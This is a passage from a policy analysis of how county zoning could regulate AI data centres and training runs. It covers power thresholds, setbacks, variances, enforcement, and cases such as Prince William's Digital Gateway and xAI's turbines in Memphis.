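| 22 kilowatts | MIRI's 16-chip limit | 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
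| 2.5 megawatts | Pasco County, Florida | 1,800 | 16 days | 4.4 years |
| 25 megawatts | Worked example | 17,900 | 39 hours | 160 days |
| 50 megawatts | Florida state law | 35,700 | 19 hours | 81 days |
| 100 megawatts | Virginia state law | 71,400 | 10 hours | 41 days |

Newer chips do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, imply about 1.2 kilowatts, including overhead, for each H100's worth of computing. At that ratio, a 25-megawatt building holds the equivalent of about 21,000 H100s and reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in 33 hours and 10²⁶ in about 137 days. Software also matters. Scher and colleagues' assumptions would cut the 16-chip figure from five years to two, mainly because they include a faster but less precise number format, and a meter cannot show which format the chips are using.

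A county could thus prohibit every data centre above 25 megawatts, and a smaller one could still take less than two days to finish a training run that MIRI's draft treaty would ban. Even a data centre that DeKalb allows by right could complete such a run. The county's planners estimate that data centres can draw up to 150 watts per square foot. At that rate, the largest medium data centre would draw about 15 megawatts, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 65 hours. To rule out such runs with a power limit alone, a county would have to set it near 22 kilowatts, which would also cover the server rooms of many hospitals and universities.

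The higher thresholds do cover the campuses where companies now train their largest models, since New Carlisle's capacity is ten times even Virginia's threshold. Whether they would continue to do so depends partly on how well companies can split a training run across sites. Ten 49-megawatt sites, each just below Florida's threshold, could together reach 10²⁶ FLOP in just over eight days if the links between them did not slow the training.

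### Why a fixed threshold wears away

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given ability. If that rate continues, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A code that defined frontier training as a run above 10²⁶ FLOP would then no longer cover training for that ability. On the 25-megawatt site, the run would take less than two days instead of more than five months, even if chips did not improve.

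The county could keep lowering its limit, with a new hearing and vote each time. But after four years, the limit would have to fall from 25 megawatts to about 0.3 megawatts to restrict the same level of AI capability. Older data centres commonly draw one or two megawatts, so a rule originally aimed at a few giant campuses would also cover ordinary business computing.

How serious this is depends on which companies the rule is meant to cover. Frontier companies will probably keep building very large clusters, so a fixed threshold may continue to cover the leaders while missing companies that train equally capable models a few years later at much smaller sites. Rules about the electricity grid do not become outdated in this way, because 25 megawatts is the same load on the local substation whatever the chips are computing.

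### The use, the user and the work

Zoning traditionally governs what people do on land, whoever they are. A county can require a conditional use permit for data centres, but it generally can't require one only for data centres that belong to OpenAI. A data centre makes the same noise under any owner, and a permit normally stays with the land after a sale. Rules about a developer's safety record or security practices belong in an operator licence.

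Training is harder to classify. Companies do it on the land, so it looks like a use, but zoning usually separates activities because they affect their surroundings differently, as a nightclub and a bookshop do. A hall of AI chips needs similar fans, substations and generators whether it trains models or serves them. The Department of Commerce's model act requires the same rules for buildings of the same class within a district, so an owner could object that the county had split one class in two for reasons unrelated to land. The county would reply that public safety is a proper purpose of zoning and that courts accept any classification that is fairly debatable. This reply is weaker where Dillon's Rule applies, because the county would also have to show that the state had given it power over the activity.

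Virginia's law shows how narrow that power can be. An owner who wants land rezoned may volunteer binding conditions, known as proffers. The general proffer statute in the Code of Virginia requires each condition to relate to the "physical development or physical operation of the property". A limit on generator testing clearly qualifies. A promise never to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP might not, although a lawyer could argue that running chips is a physical operation. A company willing to make that promise might therefore be unable to make it a binding condition of the rezoning.

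A limit on training could also be challenged on free-speech grounds, though no court appears to have ruled on such a challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer could argue that a model deserves the same protection and that limiting the computation is like limiting how long a newspaper may run its presses. The county could answer that training is an industrial process and that a FLOP limit applies regardless of what the model is trained to say. Courts are generally more tolerant of content-neutral rules than of rules based on content, so a FLOP limit would be easier to defend than a ban on training models to write political messages.

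Cities have successfully zoned protected speech. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court let a city keep adult cinemas at least 1,000 feet from homes, churches, parks and schools. It accepted that the city wanted to prevent crime and falling property values around the cinemas, not to suppress the films. A county could defend a limit on data centre noise with the same reasoning, even if a publisher ran the data centre. The reasoning gives much less support to a limit on training, because the harm the county feared would come from the model itself and could happen anywhere people used it.

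## Setbacks and distance rules

Renton's ban on adult cinemas within 1,000 feet of homes is a distance rule similar to a setback. Such rules make sense only for harms that weaken enough with distance to become acceptable.

### Which harms weaken with distance

Noise fits this premise well, since sound from a compact source in open air falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid report measured noise of 40 to 59 dBA (decibels weighted to match human hearing) in communities. Under the 6-decibel rule, a cooling yard that produces 59 dBA at 200 feet would produce about 45 dBA at 1,000 feet, which is the World Health Organization's night-time guideline for road traffic, and about 37 dBA at half a mile. Real sites are less regular, because noise close to a long row of fans falls by only about 3 decibels per doubling, and a low hum carries further than a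 high whine. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid also caution that the evidence on data centre noise is limited and comes mostly from individual sites.

Some residents want far greater distances. The Montgomery County Coalition to Protect Neighborhoods (2026) asked the county council in Maryland for a three-mile setback, citing reports of sound at 2 and 2.5 miles. By the same arithmetic, the 59 dBA yard would produce about 21 dBA at three miles, which is less than the usual background noise at night. This estimate doesn't rule out very low-frequency sound, which the dBA scale largely ignores. But the coalition's evidence is thin. It cites a Sierra Club fact sheet and a second source whose web address appears to belong to an article about a midshipmen's honour code.

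Exhaust from diesel generators also thins out as it mixes with cleaner air, at a rate affected by wind direction and chimney height. Engineers can use a dispersion model to estimate the concentration at any house, but Texas does not require one for a typical data centre construction permit, according to *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025). Cleaner engines can reduce exposure as much as distance does. Montgomery County planners Berbert, Govoni and Sharma note in *ZTA 26-01, Commercial Uses* (2026) that generators meeting Tier 4, the strictest federal standard, emit over 90 per cent less nitrogen oxide and soot than the Tier 1 models of the 1990s.

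Distance also reduces the harm from fire, since radiant heat drops off steeply, though smoke travels further. It gives only partial protection against physical attack. Distance protects neighbours from a blast, and open ground gives guards more time to spot an intruder. But distance does little against a drone or missile, and a remote site may be far from the nearest police station.

Distance gives almost no protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief on another continent can copy them over a network. A wide buffer might hinder someone on the next plot who is trying to eavesdrop on the equipment, but that is a small part of the risk of theft. A buffer also doesn't protect anyone from what a trained model can do.

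### Where the tape measure starts

Local codes differ in what they measure as much as in the distances they require. Fairfax County adopted its present approach in September 2024. Sangamon County, Illinois, followed in July 2025 with an ordinance that Illinois Times describes as "quietly introduced". Linn County, Iowa, set out its distances in a January staff draft, *Chapter 107 Unified Development Code (UDC) Text Amendments* (2026). The ordinance that the county board took up in February had the same 1,000-foot distance, according to Inside Climate News' *Facing Its Third Data Center, an Iowa County Rolls Out Extensive Zoning*. Tucson, Arizona, adopted its rules by 6 votes to 1 on 5 August 2026, according to the City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026). The starting point shown for Tucson comes from the city's *Draft Redline Code Amendment Large-Scale Data Centers*.

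| Place | Distance | Measured from | Measured to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfax County | 200 feet | Building | Residential lot line |
| Fairfax County | 300 feet, unless the building stands in between | Generators and similar equipment | Residential lot line |
| Sangamon County | 750 feet, or 30 times the height of a building over 25 feet tall | Edge of the project's land | House |
| Linn County | 1,000 feet | Nearest building wall | Edge of residentially zoned property |
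| Tucson | 2,640 feet (half a mile) | Edge of the site | Residential zones and schools |

In Linn County, the draft's 1,000-foot setback does not protect a farmhouse on land zoned for agriculture. Only the general rule applies there, which keeps data centres 200 feet from property lines. Sangamon County's zoning code protects houses whatever their zoning, but sets the distance as a multiple of the data centre's height. A 60-foot hall must be 1,800 feet away, and one at the 100-foot limit must be 3,000 feet away. A height multiple makes sense for wind turbines, which can fall over, but height is a poor guide to noise, because a company can put the same fans on a lower, wider building. A Sangamon homeowner can sign a notarised waiver that cuts the required distance to 200 feet.

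Aurora, Illinois, ties its rule more closely to the source of the harm. The City of Aurora's *Chapter 49* (2026), a staff draft, measured setbacks from the equipment. It required 1,500 feet between the screen around rooftop chillers and a home's property line, and 1,000 feet for generators and chillers on the ground. CBS News' *Aurora City Council approves proposed restrictions for new data centers* reported that the version that passed requires 1,500 feet for both chillers and generators. Under the draft, a home built later inside the protected distance would not invalidate an existing permit.

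Some distance rules serve purposes other than preventing nuisance. Fairfax keeps data centres a mile from Metro stations, presumably to save that land for homes and shops. DeKalb County's draft included a similar half-mile rule, along with distances of 500 feet from residential parcels and 750 feet from parks, but commissioners rejected the whole draft in June, according to the county's *Data Center Text Amendment* (2026).

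In April, the City of Tucson's *Large-Scale Data Centers Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026) proposed keeping data centres 1,320 feet from homes and schools and 400 feet from commercial zones. By August, those distances had increased to 2,640 and 1,000 feet. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council approves regulations on large-scale data centers* (2026) reported that residents still said the rules were too weak, and that the council told staff to keep studying an outright ban. Doubling the distance cuts noise at the nearest house by about 6 decibels, but it also quadruples the area around each house where data centres can't be built.

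### How much land is left

Suppose homes surround a square parcel with sides of length *L*, and the code requires any building to stand at least a distance *s* from every edge. The company can build on a smaller square with sides of *L* − 2*s*, so the usable share of the land is (1 − 2*s*/*L*)². A 100-acre parcel has sides of about 2,087 feet. With a 1,000-foot setback, the usable square is about 87 feet across.

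| Parcel | 200 feet | 500 feet | 1,000 feet | 2,640 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 acres | 16% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 acres | 65% | 27% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 575 acres | 85% | 64% | 36% | 0 |
| 1,200 acres | 89% | 74% | 52% | 7% |

The 575-acre row matches a tract of farmland in Saline, Michigan, that a developer wanted rezoned in 2025. After a lawsuit, the two sides settled on a project using 250 acres, according to the AI Now Institute's *Siting*. A 1,000-foot setback on every side would have left 207 acres to build on. The 1,200-acre row matches Amazon's campus at New Carlisle.

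These figures are a worst case. If homes adjoin only one side of the 100-acre parcel, a 1,000-foot setback leaves 52 per cent of it. The formula also shows why setbacks favour large developers. A company needs about 66 acres to fit a single-storey building the size of one at Stargate Abilene, about 485,000 square feet, with 500-foot setbacks on every side. That is about six acres of land for each acre of building. A 20,000-square-foot data centre, about the size of a drugstore, needs 30 acres, or 65 for each acre of building. Its operator can't spread the cost of the empty land over billions of dollars' worth of chips, even though the smaller building probably makes less noise.

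Measuring from the edge of the site, as in Tucson's draft, removes this advantage, because buying more land no longer creates a buffer. It can also close far more land. Each house rules out a circle around it with an area of π*s*², where *s* is the setback. That is about 3 acres at 200 feet, 72 acres at 1,000 feet, and 503 acres at half a mile. In a rural county with one farmhouse in the middle of every square mile, a half-mile rule would close 79 per cent of the land. The rest would be separate 137-acre patches between the circles, all too small for a campus the size of New Carlisle. The rule would in effect ban campuses of that size, even though the county board had never voted for a ban.

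### Montgomery County's industrial land

Three council members in Montgomery County, a populous suburb of Washington, introduced a zoning bill for data centres in January 2026. In a memo published by the County Council, they said they rejected both a free hand for the industry and "insurmountable barriers". The bill limited data centres to industrial zones and added 500 feet to each ordinary setback wherever the site touched a residential or mixed residential zone.

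Three weeks later the planning staff compared the bill with a map of the county. Berbert and colleagues counted 896 industrial properties covering 3,211 acres, with a median size of one acre. A square one-acre lot is about 209 feet across. The 264 properties next to the protected zones averaged 4.16 acres, and few if any had room for the setback. If the setback applies on all four sides, a square parcel needs more than 23 acres before a company can build anything.

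The staff also tested a simpler rule, a flat 500 feet from any residential zone. It would affect 703 of the 896 properties, or 78 per cent, but only about 40 per cent of the acreage. The burden would therefore fall mostly on owners of small lots. Two sites, the Dickerson facilities and the Travilah quarry, make up 613 acres, nearly a fifth of the county's industrial land. Berbert and colleagues suggested requiring 500 feet for the largest data centres and less for smaller ones.

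The bill would also have ruled out data centres like the county's two largest. They occupy about 10 and 14 acres, too little to keep 500 feet clear on every side, and both are outside the industrial zones.

Montgomery Planning (2026) expected only "a limited number of sites" to qualify. MoCo Monitor's *ZTA 26-01 Would Limit Data Centers to Industrial Zones* (2026) reports that planners found only one or two locations in the county that could hold a hyperscale facility, meaning a very large data centre. The article is an AI-processed summary of a June statement by the council president, Natali Fani-González, so the figure is second-hand, though it is consistent with the map. It also doesn't isolate the setback's effect, because by June the proposal included clean-energy, cooling and backup-power requirements as well. One company, Atmosphere Data Centers, was already planning a campus at Dickerson,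 so a rule written to restrain the industry could have left it with hardly any local competition.

In July the sponsors dropped the indirect approach. *Data Center Legislation* (Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles, 2026) proposed to define hyperscale data centres and prohibit them in every zone until the county had written permanent rules. The Banner reported that on 28 July the council unanimously passed an 18-month moratorium along with a zoning bill that defined a data centre as a facility needing at least 25 megawatts. The open ban was stricter on large campuses than the setback, but its definition left out the small server rooms that the setback would have affected most. The open ban also let residents and developers argue about the actual policy.

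### What wind and solar setbacks did

Wind and solar developers have dealt with such rules for longer, and researchers have measured the effects. *Impact of siting ordinances on land availability for wind and solar development* (Lopez, Cole and colleagues, 2023) applies setbacks from American local ordinances to a detailed map of where turbines and panels could go, then models what would happen if local setbacks applied across the whole country. The strictest cases cut the potential wind resource by up to 87 per cent and the solar resource by up to 38 per cent. Solar panels can fill the ground up to the setback line, but turbines usually have to be set back further, often by a multiple of their height, so scattered houses close off much more land to them.

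That study measured where developers could build, whereas *Way Off* (Stede and May, 2020) examined actual permits in Germany. In 2014 Bavaria began requiring turbines to stand at least ten times their height from housing, which means two kilometres for a 200-metre turbine. Stede and May compared the change in permits there with the change in German states without the rule, and found that it cut Bavarian permits by up to 90 per cent, roughly in line with the loss of available land.

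A setback rule that would cripple the wind industry might not stop a developer from building a frontier training cluster. A country that wants a lot of wind power needs thousands of turbine sites, whereas an AI developer needs only a few campuses. Losing 87 per cent of the land would matter less to the developer if the remaining 13 per cent included good sites near high-voltage lines. If a county had only two large industrial sites, a rule that excluded both would keep training clusters out of that county, but not out of others.

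### Deriving a distance from a dose

In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission issued reactor siting criteria, Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, that required distances to be worked out for each reactor instead of prescribing one for all. The applicant had to assume a major accident, generally a substantial meltdown of the core. Engineers estimated how much radioactive material would escape from the core, how much would leak out of the containment building, and how the weather would carry it. From this they calculated the dose a person would receive at each distance.

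The dose determined two boundaries. The first enclosed the exclusion area, where the operator had to have authority over all activities, including the power to remove people. A person standing on this boundary for the first two hours of the release was to receive no more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. The second boundary enclosed the low population zone, which surrounded the exclusion area and had few enough residents that the authorities could protect them in an emergency. The same dose limits applied there, but for a person who stayed on the boundary the whole time the radioactive cloud was passing.

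The third distance, from the reactor to the nearest densely populated centre of more than about 25,000 people, had to be at least one and a third times the distance from the reactor to the outer edge of the low population zone. If that edge was three miles away, the town had to be at least four miles away. For later applications, a 1996 revision replaced the two dose limits with a single limit of 25 rem, combining external and internal exposure. It also applied the exclusion-area test to the worst two hours instead of the first two.

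Under this method, operators benefit from better engineering because a containment building that leaks less brings the boundaries closer and allows a smaller site. Fairfax's 200-foot requirement is the same however much noise a building makes.

A county could calculate noise setbacks in much the same way. Aurora's draft set a night-time limit of 49 dBA at the data centre's property line. If the equipment produces 59 dBA at 200 feet, the level falls to 49 at about 630 feet. Using quieter fans to cut the noise at the source by 6 decibels would halve that distance to about 320 feet. Dispersion models can be used to calculate setbacks for exhaust. Neighbours can dispute the assumptions behind these calculations, such as how many fans run at once on the hottest night, but the dispute would at least be about the harm itself. Many codes already require a noise study but then apply a fixed distance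 regardless of its result.

An equivalent for AI training would need three similar pieces. The first is an estimate of what could go wrong, such as the theft of a model that can help make a biological weapon, and how likely it is. The second is an account of how the harm spreads from the cluster to its victims. The third is a limit on how much risk the public should bear. Researchers can make some progress on the first by testing what models can do, and legislators could in principle settle the third. The comparison with reactors fails on the second, because a copied model is just as capable 5,000 miles away. The calculated risk would be the same at every distance, so a cluster's location would not affect whether it met the limit.

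No regulator appears to have published a calculation of setbacks for AI training sites based on risk estimates, and better estimates would not produce a setback distance. They could help decide whether a company should train a model at all, or how many employees should have access to its weights, and that number doesn't depend on whether the campus is beside a school or in the desert.

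## Permits, variances and enforcement

A half-mile setback keeps a data centre away from a school only if officials enforce it. Zoning boards can waive most of the distances in a code, and once a data centre is running, inspectors have to notice when its owner breaks a rule. Zoning limits on where companies train AI would depend on the same boards and inspectors.

### The hardship test

Statutes allow a variance for "unnecessary hardship", a phrase courts have spent decades narrowing. *The Zoning Board of Adjustment* (Dukeminier and Stapleton, 1962) lists five conditions drawn from the ordinance and case law that governed Lexington, Kentucky, and an owner had to meet all of them. Something exceptional about the lot, such as its shape or slope, must leave it with no reasonable use or return under the rules. The owner must not have created the hardship. The hardship must be peculiar to the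 lot, and it must not be so common that planners could deal with it by a general rule. The variance must not change the character of the area or harm the public.

The law firm McBrayer describes a Kentucky case that met this test, in which an appeal court approved a variance for a house close to the street because a sinkhole took up the back of the lot. A data centre developer would rarely meet it, because a company that buys 100 acres knowing that the setbacks leave room for only one small hall has created its own problem.

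An area variance, which some codes call a bulk or dimensional variance, relaxes a measurement such as a setback or height limit. A use variance allows something the district prohibits, such as a petrol station among houses. Courts are stricter about use variances, and North Carolina's courts have held them illegal for decades. Since the 1950s, some courts elsewhere have applied a less strict test to area variances because they expect these variances to do neighbours less harm (Owens and Brueggemann, 2004, *A Survey of Experience with Zoning Variances*).

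That reasoning suits a garage better than a data centre. A variance that cut a half-mile setback to 200 feet would formally be an area variance, but on many sites it would decide whether the campus could be built. A variance also stays with the land when the owner sells, so a board that grants one because it trusts the operator may later face a different operator.

### How boards apply the test

Dukeminier and Stapleton followed the Lexington board for 17 months from January 1960, through 167 cases. The board granted 44 of 51 requests for area variances other than for signs, while the planning staff had recommended granting 20. By their reading of the files, Dukeminier and Stapleton found that at most 20 requests met the legal test, so at least 24 of the grants were unlawful. Owners usually argued that they needed more room for a family or a business, or that other buildings nearby already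 broke the rules.

The board's decisions were also erratic. In April 1960 it let one owner keep a carport built without a permit, and a month later it ordered an owner two doors away to remove one. In another case, a board member's architectural firm had drawn the plans for a bottling plant that broke the rules. Somebody removed the firm's name from the copy that went to the board, which approved the variance unanimously with that member present. Only two of the 167 decisions went to court, partly because an owner who wanted a usable record had to hire a stenographer.

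The board was stricter about use variances, refusing seven and granting three. It granted one for a petrol station in a residential district, on land that the planning commission had already refused to rezone. Thirteen neighbours objected to the station. In another case, the board ruled against a man who kept goats in his back garden, to which twenty-five neighbours had objected.

Owens and Brueggemann surveyed zoning officials across North Carolina and found that boards there had considered 1,806 petitions over twelve months and granted 1,295, or 72 per cent. Most officials thought their boards usually followed the legal standards, though those in larger cities were less confident. The approval rate probably exaggerates how lenient the boards were, because staff in nearly half the jurisdictions told owners how likely they were to succeed, and some owners with weak cases presumably gave up.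 However, the American Planning Association's *Avoiding Idiotic Variances* describes approval rates of 70 to 95 per cent as not unusual across the country.

Neighbours seem to influence decisions. In 67 per cent of the North Carolina jurisdictions that answered, officials said opposition at the hearing lowered an owner's chances, and in 70 per cent they said support raised them. These are officials' impressions, so they do not show how many decisions changed. Few people challenged the results in court. Of the 17 appeals that judges decided during the year, boards won ten and lost five, and judges sent two back for another decision.

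Practice in Lexington had improved by 2008, but the board still sometimes overrules its staff. LexingtonKY.news' *Lexington Board of Adjustment reverses staff, approves Pyke Road setback variance* reports that the board let a homeowner build eight feet from a side street where the code required 30, although the staff saw no unique hardship.

### Exceptions to a rule against rare harm

A noise rule that boards often waive still does some good, because each refusal protects some neighbours from noise. But if one badly sited or badly guarded cluster is enough to cause a rare disaster, a single exception can defeat a rule meant to prevent it. Suppose ten companies each ask a different board for an exception, and each board has a 72 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.28¹⁰, or about three in a million. Even if each board had only a 10 per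 cent chance of agreeing, at least one company would get its exception 65 per cent of the time.

The 72 per cent figure is unlikely to carry over to frontier training clusters. It comes mostly from requests to build a house or an extension a little closer to the property line, and a board would probably examine a gigawatt campus much more closely. But companies can choose which boards to apply to, so the most generous board matters more than the average one. Boards are also poorly equipped to judge an unfamiliar technical risk. In about half of the North Carolina jurisdictions, a typical petition took the board half an hour or less, and in about 70 per cent, expert witnesses rarely or never appeared.

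AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*, a guide for people who want to restrict data centres, suggests that local governments consider prohibiting all variances and special use permits for siting them. Failing that, it recommends an "exceedingly high" bar for use variances. It notes that developers have already sought variances from height limits by claiming financial hardship. It also recommends requiring a conditional use permit for every data centre, though in many codes that is the same as a special use permit. The proposed prohibition is presumably meant to stop special use permits from letting data centres into districts that otherwise exclude them.

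Variances are usually defended as a necessary safety valve. New York City's first zoning code, adopted in 1916, was about seven pages long and covered more than five million people, so its drafters knew it would treat some lots unfairly. They also feared that courts would strike down zoning altogether if it allowed no exceptions. Refusing variances still carries some legal risk. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a rule that leaves land with no economically beneficial use is, with limited exceptions, a taking for which the government must pay. But an owner who can't build a data centre can usually still farm the land or put up a warehouse, so a ban on variances for data centres alone would seldom meet that test.

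Practical mistakes in the code are a better reason to keep variances. A company might need to put a guard post or a water tank for firefighting inside a setback, and refusing would make the site less safe. A code could allow variances for small structures like these but not for the main building's distance from homes, its size or its use. Fairfax County is less strict and lets its board approve a shorter distance by special exception, which normally doesn't require proof of hardship.

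### Loudoun's move to case-by-case approval

Until March 2025, a company could build a data centre by right in several of Loudoun County's districts. On 18 March the supervisors voted 7–2 to require a special exception, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*. Each project now needs hearings before the planning commission and the supervisors. Loudoun County's *Phase 1* shows that the change covered even the general industrial district and the one for mining and heavy industry.

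The supervisors generally let companies that had applied before 12 February 2025 continue under the old rules if the site was more than 500 feet from homes. Fitzgerald and Yurrita (2026) reported in *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* that ending this exemption would have stopped 23 projects, and that the board put off the decision on 1 September. Cornfield (2026) reported in *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* that the board voted in November to delay approvals of new data centres and substations for 12 months. The county had said in 2024 that it had no power to impose a moratorium, so a developer may well challenge the pause in court.

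Neighbouring Prince William County made a similar change in September 2026. Its supervisors voted unanimously to shrink the zone where data centres need no special permission and to require a special use permit for most new data centres outside it. Lewis noted in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals* that the vote did not affect data centres already built, under construction or operating under an existing site plan.

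Case-by-case approval lets a board respond to projects that no one foresaw when the code was written, which matters because AI changes quickly. But the outcome can depend on who wins the next county election. This leaves companies unsure what will satisfy the board and residents unsure whether a refusal will last.

### When the board misses a deadline

Some states protect applicants from endless delay by treating an application as approved if the local government doesn't act on it in time. In Muncy Township, Pennsylvania, a developer applied in April 2026 to build a data centre complex on about 100 acres. The township held no hearing within 60 days, and the developer published a notice that the project had "deemed approval". In early December, the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Judge says appeal of Muncy Township data center's 'deemed approval' can move* (2026) reported that a county judge had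 let a neighbouring couple's appeal go ahead. The couple have also joined a case in a state court arguing that approval without a hearing violates due process and Pennsylvania's constitutional right to clean air and pure water. The township's solicitor said litigation could take about five years.

Deemed approval, which grants a permit when a council misses its deadline, is a reasonable remedy when the council neglects a homeowner's application. For a use that might cause severe harm, it puts the public at risk because of a clerical failure. A state could instead protect developers by letting them ask a court to order a decision within a fixed time, so that a missed deadline would lead to a hearing rather than a permit.

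### The Digital Gateway

The largest recent test of discretionary approval in Virginia ended because of a newspaper notice. Developers wanted to build up to 37 data centres, with about 22 million square feet of floor space, on farmland beside Manassas National Battlefield Park in Prince William County. The county changed its long-term plan in 2022 to accommodate them, and three rezonings covering 1,760 acres came before the board of supervisors in December 2023. The planning commission and county staff both recommended refusal. At a 27-hour meeting, a motion to refuse the rezonings tied 4–4, and the board then approved them 4–3, with one abstention.

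State law required two newspaper notices at least six days apart. The county's clerk had sent the first notice to *The Washington Post* but had not confirmed it by the deadline, so it never ran. The county then bought notices on 2, 5 and 9 December for a hearing on the 12th. The notices told residents where they could read the proposed ordinances, but the documents were not available until the 7th. One supervisor moved to postpone the hearing and advertise it properly, but the motion failed 5–3.

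In August 2025 a trial judge declared the rezonings void. The Court of Appeals unanimously agreed on 31 March 2026. Judge Raphael (2026), in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*, held that the county had broken both state law and its own ordinance, and that residents could enforce the notice rules even if they had known about the hearing and spoken at it. The county and one developer, Compass, gave up in April. The other developer, QTS, withdrew its appeal to the state supreme court on 2 July and ended the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

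All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026) reported that the change to the county's long-term plan was still in place at the end of November. Another developer could therefore seek a new rezoning, but the board is less welcoming now. In July it unanimously refused a similar change for a nearly 2,000-acre site, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

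The reasoning in this case could also be used against opponents of data centres, because Virginia's notice rules apply to any zoning ordinance, including one that restricts data centres. If a county mistimed the advertisement for a location limit, a court could void the limit without having to consider whether it was wise.

### What a zoning officer can see

A zoning administrator or building inspector usually reviews a project when the company applies for permits and again when it asks to occupy the finished building. Fairfax County, for example, requires a second noise study after construction, before it issues the permit to use the building. Officers can also measure distances and heights, count generators and check that walls hide the equipment. Once the building is in use, most enforcement begins with a complaint.

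Inspecting the inside of a data center is harder. Under *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the owner of commercial premises can refuse to let an inspector into the private areas without a warrant. Even with a warrant, the inspector would see racks of identical machines and could not tell by looking which models they were training, if any.

If the officer finds a violation, a stop-work order halts construction. The county can also fine the owner, revoke a permit or ask a court for an injunction, which the owner must obey or be punished for contempt. Fines are often tiny. AI Now Institute criticises Benton County, Arkansas, for setting the penalty for breaking its data centre ordinance at $1,000. Even if the county could collect that every day, it would come to $365,000 a year, less than a thousandth of one per cent of what Epoch AI estimates the New Carlisle campus cost.

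Orders to stop are stronger, but owners can delay them by appealing. Under the enabling act reproduced in CALI's *The Zoning System*, an appeal to the board of adjustment suspends enforcement unless the officer certifies that waiting would put life or property in imminent peril. That delay is tolerable when the dispute is over a fence, but the Lexington board met one afternoon a month, and a data centre could finish a large training run between meetings.

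Boards also find it hard to order the removal of something already built. In Lexington, twelve owners asked for area variances after breaking the rules, and nine got them. One was an experienced builder whose permit the inspector had issued by mistake. He ignored a stop order, substantially finished the building and then got his variance. A county board seems unlikely to be tougher on a finished campus that cost billions of dollars and pays a large share of local taxes.

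### New chips in an old building

Zoning review normally begins with new construction, an expansion or a change of use, so replacing the servers in a data hall would not normally trigger it. The Digital Gateway approvals, as Raphael describes them, capped floor area, building height and noise. A company could have replaced every chip in the buildings without exceeding any of those limits.

Such a replacement can greatly increase a site's computing power. Nvidia's H100 can do about 3.2 times as many 16-bit operations per second as its predecessor, the A100, and is rated to draw 1.75 times the power. A company that replaced A100s with H100s and kept its electricity use constant would get about 1.8 times as much computation from the same building, and the neighbours would hear no difference. Switching the machines from serving a model to training one can be even simpler, since it may require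 only different software.

A refit that needs more cooling or electricity is easier to catch, because new chillers, generators or substations usually need permits. AI Now Institute would extend conditional use permits to expansions, including the conversion of existing sites into very large ones. A county could also cap a site's electrical load as a condition of approval and check compliance against the utility's records. Neither rule would catch a company that did more computing with the same power.

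### Turbines in Memphis

The Memphis area has struggled to regulate gas turbines, which should be much easier to regulate than chips because they are large, loud and hot, and stand outdoors. In 2024 the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first Colossus cluster in a former appliance factory and brought in turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits, treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit for up to 364 days.

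In January 2025 the company applied for a permit to run 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed them, published aerial photographs showing 35. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken for the centre showed heat coming from 33. In July the department issued a permit for 15, about a year after the first turbines arrived.

The exemption for temporary equipment gave the department little reason to act while the company expanded, and city leaders wanted the investment. Zoning officials probably had little to review, since the building was already a factory. An advocacy group that hired an aircraft told the public more about the site than the government did. Officials couldn't settle how many turbines were running in plain view, so they are unlikely to keep track of which models a company trains indoors.

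By autumn 2026 public opposition in Memphis was strong enough for the city council to consider a one-year moratorium on data centres. It chose a shorter pause, according to BDCnetwork's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026).

Loudoun has far more experience of data centres but has had similar trouble. Vantage Data Centers runs turbines around the clock at a campus in Sterling because the utility, Dominion Energy, had said it could not connect the site until 2040. Residents complained for months about fumes and a constant high-pitched noise. They may get relief, because Dominion has now agreed to supply the campus in about two years so that Vantage can remove the turbines. All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026) reported that the deal preceded the county's approval of a substation Dominion wanted.

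### Vested rights in Trenton, Ohio

A vested right lets a developer finish a project under the rules that applied when officials approved it. The developer commonly has to show that it held a valid permit and spent substantial money in reliance on it. Without some such protection, a council could approve a building and then ban it after construction had begun.

Events in Trenton will soon show how strong that protection is. The city changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres in an industrial district. That September it began approving plans by the property developer Prologis for a campus of nearly a million square feet that would need 250 megawatts, and on 16 December it issued a zoning certificate. A resident appealed against the site plan in April 2026 and lost in June, and the city kept issuing permits in the meantime. In November, voters amended the city charter to ban construction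 of data centres that need more than 25 megawatts.

On 9 November, the residents' lawyers demanded that the city revoke the zoning certificate. Three days later, Prologis sued in federal court. The company says it has spent more than $42 million and that the city cannot apply the amendment to a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project" (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). The city says it will defend the case.

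Prologis's claim looks strong on the facts it alleges. The company had its certificate almost a year before the vote, and the city kept issuing permits during construction. Vested rights exist to protect owners when voters later change their minds, even if, as the residents could argue, a charter amendment expresses the voters' will more directly than a clerk's certificate does.

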